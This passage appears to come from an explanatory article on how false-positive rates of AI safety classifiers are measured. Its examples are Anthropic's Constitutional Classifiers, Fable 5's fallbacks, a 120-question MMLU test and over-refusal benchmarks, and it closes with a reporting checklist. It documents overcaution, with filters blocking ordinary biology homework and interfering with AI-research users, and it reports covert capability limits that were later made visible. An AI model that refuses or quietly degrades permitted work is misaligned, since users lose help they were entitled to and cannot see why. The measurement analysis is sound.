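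The approximation fails when the flag rate is close to the base rate of dangerous requests. If 400 requests per million were dangerous, a flag rate of 0.05% could mean a false-positive rate anywhere from 0.01% to 0.05%. The error grows as filters improve. A perfect filter would flag every dangerous request and nothing else, so its flag rate would equal the base rate while its false-positive rate was zero.

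Even a good approximation doesn't show which users get blocked. A filter that wrongly stops 40% of virologists' requests, as in the earlier example, can still have a tiny overall false-positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues found a milder version of this when they set several classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. One classifier, which reads the model's internal activity, flagged harmless science requests more often than the others did.

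The figure also depends on which dangers the filter covers. When Sharma and colleagues used their improved method with rules covering biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones, the rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%. An early prototype, tuned almost entirely to resist attacks, refused about 44% of traffic. If 0.38% is quoted as the error rate of "Constitutional Classifiers", it is the lowest of these three figures, which all come from the same paper.

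### Three ways to compare the 0.05%

Anthropic describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The arithmetic is right, but the 0.38% is the rate of extra refusals per conversation for a chemical-weapons filter, whereas the 0.05% is the rate of flags per query for a filter with a wider scope. If a typical conversation had eight queries, each with an independent 0.05% chance of a flag, about 0.4% of conversations would contain a flag, which would be no improvement. Flags probably cluster in the same conversations, which would make the real figure lower, but we can't tell from the 87% how much lower.

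Cunningham and colleagues also give rates on production queries for three earlier versions, which makes for a fairer comparison:

| Compared with | Its rate | Change to 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| The 2025 chemical-weapons filter, measured on conversations | 0.38% | 87% lower |
| Cunningham and colleagues' version of the older design | 0.073% | 32% lower |
| A two-stage filter that they built along the way | 0.036% | 39% higher |

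The final system flags more queries than the two-stage filter, but it costs about an eighth as much to run and resisted attacks better. That trade seems sensible, but a reader who saw only the 87% wouldn't know that the researchers had built a version that flagged fewer queries. The last two comparisons are also rough, because the rates probably come from different periods and models.

### What Fable 5's figures refer to

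When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it announced that the model's safeguards triggered, on average, in "less than 5% of sessions". Someone who remembered the 0.05% might conclude that the filters had become a hundred times stricter, or that somebody had misplaced a decimal point. In fact the two figures describe different filters on different models. Several other percentages are also easy to confuse with them:

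| Figure | What Anthropic counted | What it divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Sessions with at least one fallback | Fable 5 sessions in early data |
| 0.05% | Queries that the weapons filter flagged | Queries to Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 |
| About 5.5% | Queries that the same filter's first stage sent for a closer check | Queries to Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 |
| About 0.03% | Traffic that limits on AI development would affect (an estimate) | Fable 5 traffic |
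| 0.01% and 0.49% | Refusals of harmless test prompts | All harmless test prompts, sent through the API and Claude.ai respectively |

Only the last row is limited to requests already labeled harmless. The figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety report on Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5. Anthropic used prompts on 16 sensitive subjects in seven languages and left Fable 5's classifiers and fallbacks on. In Claude.ai, Fable 5 refused exactly as often as the older Opus 4.8.

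That result seems to conflict with the complaints about Fable 5, but the test counted prompts that the model "declined to engage with". If Opus 4.8 answered after a fallback, Anthropic probably counted the prompt as answered. A filter could then divert every biology question to the weaker model and still score 0%.

The "under 5%" figure is the share of sessions that had a fallback. A session might be a single question or an afternoon of programming with hundreds of requests. If sessions averaged 100 requests, and 5% of sessions had exactly one fallback and the rest had none, the rate per request would be 0.05%. The two figures could therefore both be correct.

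Counting sessions can also understate the effect on a user. According to Anthropic's help page, the app stays on the Opus model for the rest of the conversation after a fallback, unless the user switches back. A session in which Opus, the weaker model, wrote nearly every reply counts the same as one in which it wrote only the last reply.

The limits that worked for the 0.05% don't help here, because the base rate depends on what Anthropic counts as dangerous. At launch, Anthropic told developers that Fable 5 would fall back on every topic related to biology and cybersecurity. Nearly every fallback may have been correct if all those topics count as in scope, or mistaken if only requests that would help an attacker count as dangerous. The share of sessions with a mistaken block could therefore be almost zero or almost 5%.

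The 0.03% figure covers another set of restrictions, the limits on AI development. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card's estimate that these limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, "concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations". If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic and received all of the interventions, at least 30% of their requests would be affected. They are probably heavier users than average, which would lower the share. Even so, a low overall rate could mean frequent interference for an AI research group.

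These limits produced no fallbacks until Anthropic made them visible, within days of the launch, so a later count of sessions with fallbacks would include a type of block that the launch figure of "under 5%" left out. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Anthropic's warning that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

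### Complaints and a 120-question test

The complaints about Fable 5 are compatible with the "under 5%" figure. The software developer Addy Osmani lists harmless requests that the filters sent to Opus, including one for a statistics calculator for clinical trials. Goldman reports that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". If biology students accounted for 2% of sessions, the filters could interrupt all of those sessions while the overall figure stayed under 5%.

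*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports a more systematic test. In June 2026 its author gave Fable 5 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, through Anthropic's coding tool. The test used the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects:

| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
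| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

Fable 5's filters blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36%, while Opus 4.8 answered all of them. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. This is strong evidence that the filters were blocking ordinary biology schoolwork.

The 36% means little because it depends on the mix of subjects. It would be 57% without mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, and 100% with biology alone. The test's write-up also emphasizes that high-school biology fared worse than virology. With only 15 questions in each subject, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten even if the filter treated the two identically.

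The definition of a false positive matters even more than the mix. Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5.1 limits the term to blocks on "uses the classifier is not intended to block". The launch filter was meant to stop almost all biology, so the 15 biology blocks weren't false positives under that definition. The 15 computer-security questions that got through might even count as misses, since the launch policy covered every cybersecurity topic. A student would reasonably think that the biology questions were wrongly blocked and the security questions were rightly let through.

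Such a test also goes out of date quickly. When Understanding AI's reporter asked "What is protein?" again soon after the first attempt, Fable 5 answered normally. Any published rate needs the test dates as well as the model's name, because a company can change the filter without changing the model.

### Did errors fall by 85%?

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an update had reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% "in our testing". Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. The 85% measures the drop in all biology fallbacks, and the drop in false positives depends on which requests the classifier stopped blocking.

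Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 blocks in the invented dataset are on biology requests, and that 720 of those are wrong. An 85% cut leaves 120 blocks, but they could be any of these:

| Requests that the new filter allows | Wrong blocks left | Right blocks left | Fall in wrong blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 680 harmless | 40 | 80 | 94% |
| 612 harmless, 68 dangerous | 108 | 12 | 85% |
| 600 harmless, 80 dangerous | 120 | 0 | 83% |

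Wrong blocks fall by at least 83% in every row, because most of the original blocks were wrong. If most of the original blocks by Fable 5's biology filter were also wrong, users almost certainly saw far fewer wrong blocks after the update. But the number of dangerous requests that the new filter lets through ranges from 0 to 80 across the rows, even though the 85% is the same in each.

The fall in errors is less certain if more of the original blocks were right. If reviewers counted all dual-use biology as dangerous and judged only 400 of the 800 blocks to be wrong, an 85% cut in blocks could reduce errors by 70% to 100%.

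Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research biology. This gives some reason to expect a result nearer the top row, but "generally" could describe a miss rate of 1% or 20%. To report a measured drop in errors, Anthropic would need to label random samples of the requests that the old and new filters block, using the same definition for both. It would also need to label some of the requests that only the old filter would have blocked, to find out whether any were dangerous.

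A large percentage cut can also leave many blocks in place. If the launch filter diverted nearly every biology question, a filter with 85% fewer fallbacks would still divert about one in seven.

### Test sets built to look dangerous

Researchers often measure mistaken refusals with prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process. This avoids most of the labeling problem, because the people who build the test decide in advance that each prompt is harmless. *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals* describes two influential examples. XSTest has 250 safe prompts of ten types, and 200 unsafe ones to catch models that answer everything. OR-Bench has 80,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful requests, including a harder subset of about 1,000, plus 600 toxic prompts. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025) generated the *OR-Bench*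 prompts automatically because prompts that provoke mistaken refusals are hard to write at scale.

Newer tests, such as the biology benchmark by Weidener and colleagues, focus on particular fields. *Health-ORSC-Bench* (2026), which covers health, found that large models such as GPT-5 refused harmless questions more often than some smaller models did.

These rates can't stand in for the rate on live traffic, because the tests leave out the ordinary requests that make up nearly all of it. Suppose that 2,000 of the harmless requests in the invented dataset sound alarming. The filter blocks 800 of them, along with 100 of the other 998,000 or so:

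| Harmless requests tested | Wrongly blocked | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 that sound alarming | 800 | 40% |
| All 999,880 | 900 | 0.09% |

With the same filter and correct labels, a test set made up of similar alarming requests would give a false-positive rate more than 400 times as high as live traffic would. To convert one rate into the other, the company would need to know how common such requests are among its own users. The test prompts would also need to resemble the real ones, and prompts written to trigger a filter may be harder to classify than anything users send.

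Sharma and colleagues allowed for this when they set their filter's thresholds, accepting an increase in false positives of up to half a percentage point on multi-turn WildChat conversations but up to 5 points on OR-Bench. If they had treated OR-Bench as an estimate of ordinary use, a filter at the 5-point limit would have appeared to exceed the acceptable increase tenfold.

A test can be unrepresentative even if nobody designed it to look dangerous. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when outside organisations tried to evaluate Fable 5, its fallback rate on ProgramBench, a programming test, was 100%. That rate doesn't show how often Fable 5 falls back in ordinary sessions, and Anthropic's "under 5%" figure didn't predict it.

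Fixed test sets are still better for comparing models or noticing changes to a filter, as Marshall and colleagues did. They can also show which subjects cause trouble, as the 120 exam questions did. It doesn't matter for those purposes that the overall rate is meaningless.

### One filter, six figures

The invented dataset shows how many different figures a company could truthfully publish about a single filter. Suppose that its million requests came from 50,000 sessions, that each of the 900 wrong blocks happened in a different session, and that 20,000 of the requests were about biology:

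| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 1,000 blocks ÷ 1,000,000 requests | 0.1% |
| False-positive rate | 900 wrong blocks ÷ 999,880 harmless requests | 0.09% |
| Sessions with a wrong block | 900 ÷ 50,000 sessions | 1.8% |
| Biology requests blocked | 800 ÷ 20,000 biology requests | 4% |
| Share of blocks that were wrong, depending on the voting rule | 750 to 960 ÷ 1,000 blocks | 75% to 96% |
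| Share of blocks that were wrong, depending on the definition of danger | 600 to 970 ÷ 1,000 blocks | 60% to 97% |

The figures range from 0.09% to 97%, so a company that wanted to reassure the public would quote a rate about one-thousandth of the one an angry customer would quote.

The false-positive rate barely depends on the labels when nearly all traffic is harmless. It rises from 0.06% under the broadest definition of danger to 0.097% under the narrowest.

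The session figure is closer to what a typical user experiences, but it depends on how the wrong blocks are spread across sessions. If they came three to a session, the same number of mistakes would affect 300 sessions, or 0.6%, instead of 1.8%.

The biology figure is the most useful for a biologist. The filter blocks 4% of biology requests but only 0.02% of other requests (200 of 980,000). The overall rate doesn't show this difference of almost 200 times. The 4% includes correct blocks. If 720 of the 800 biology blocks were wrong, the filter wrongly blocked about 3.6% of harmless biology requests.

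### A reporting checklist

No single percentage can serve all these readers, but a short statement can give them enough information to work out the figure they need. The example in this table supposes that the company labeled a random 200 of the 1,000 blocks:

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | What counts as dangerous, under which version of the rules, and whether deliberate blocks of harmless requests count as errors | Prohibited or high-risk dual use under the June rules; blocks in the safety margin count as errors |
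| Denominator | The raw counts behind every percentage, and whether they are requests, sessions or users | 1,000 blocks, 1,000,000 requests, 50,000 sessions |
| Sampling | How the company chose the requests, over what dates, and which traffic it left out | Random 200 of June's blocks; no customers with zero data retention |
| Labelers | Who they were, who paid them and what they could see | Two outside experts per request, who read a replayed answer and didn't know the filter's decision |
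| Agreement | How often the labelers agreed on each label, and how the company settled disputes | Both said dangerous: 12. Neither did: 163. They split on 15, and a panel called 7 of those dangerous |
| Unresolved cases | How many requests nobody could label, and the result if all or none of them were dangerous | 10 unresolved; between 85.5% and 90.5% of the sampled blocks were wrong |
| Interval | The range that allows for sampling error as well as the unresolved cases | 81% to 94% of all blocks were wrong, so the false-positive rate was about 0.08% to 0.09% |
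| User groups | Separate results for the fields, languages and types of customer that the filter affects most | The filter blocked 4% of biology requests and 0.02% of all others |
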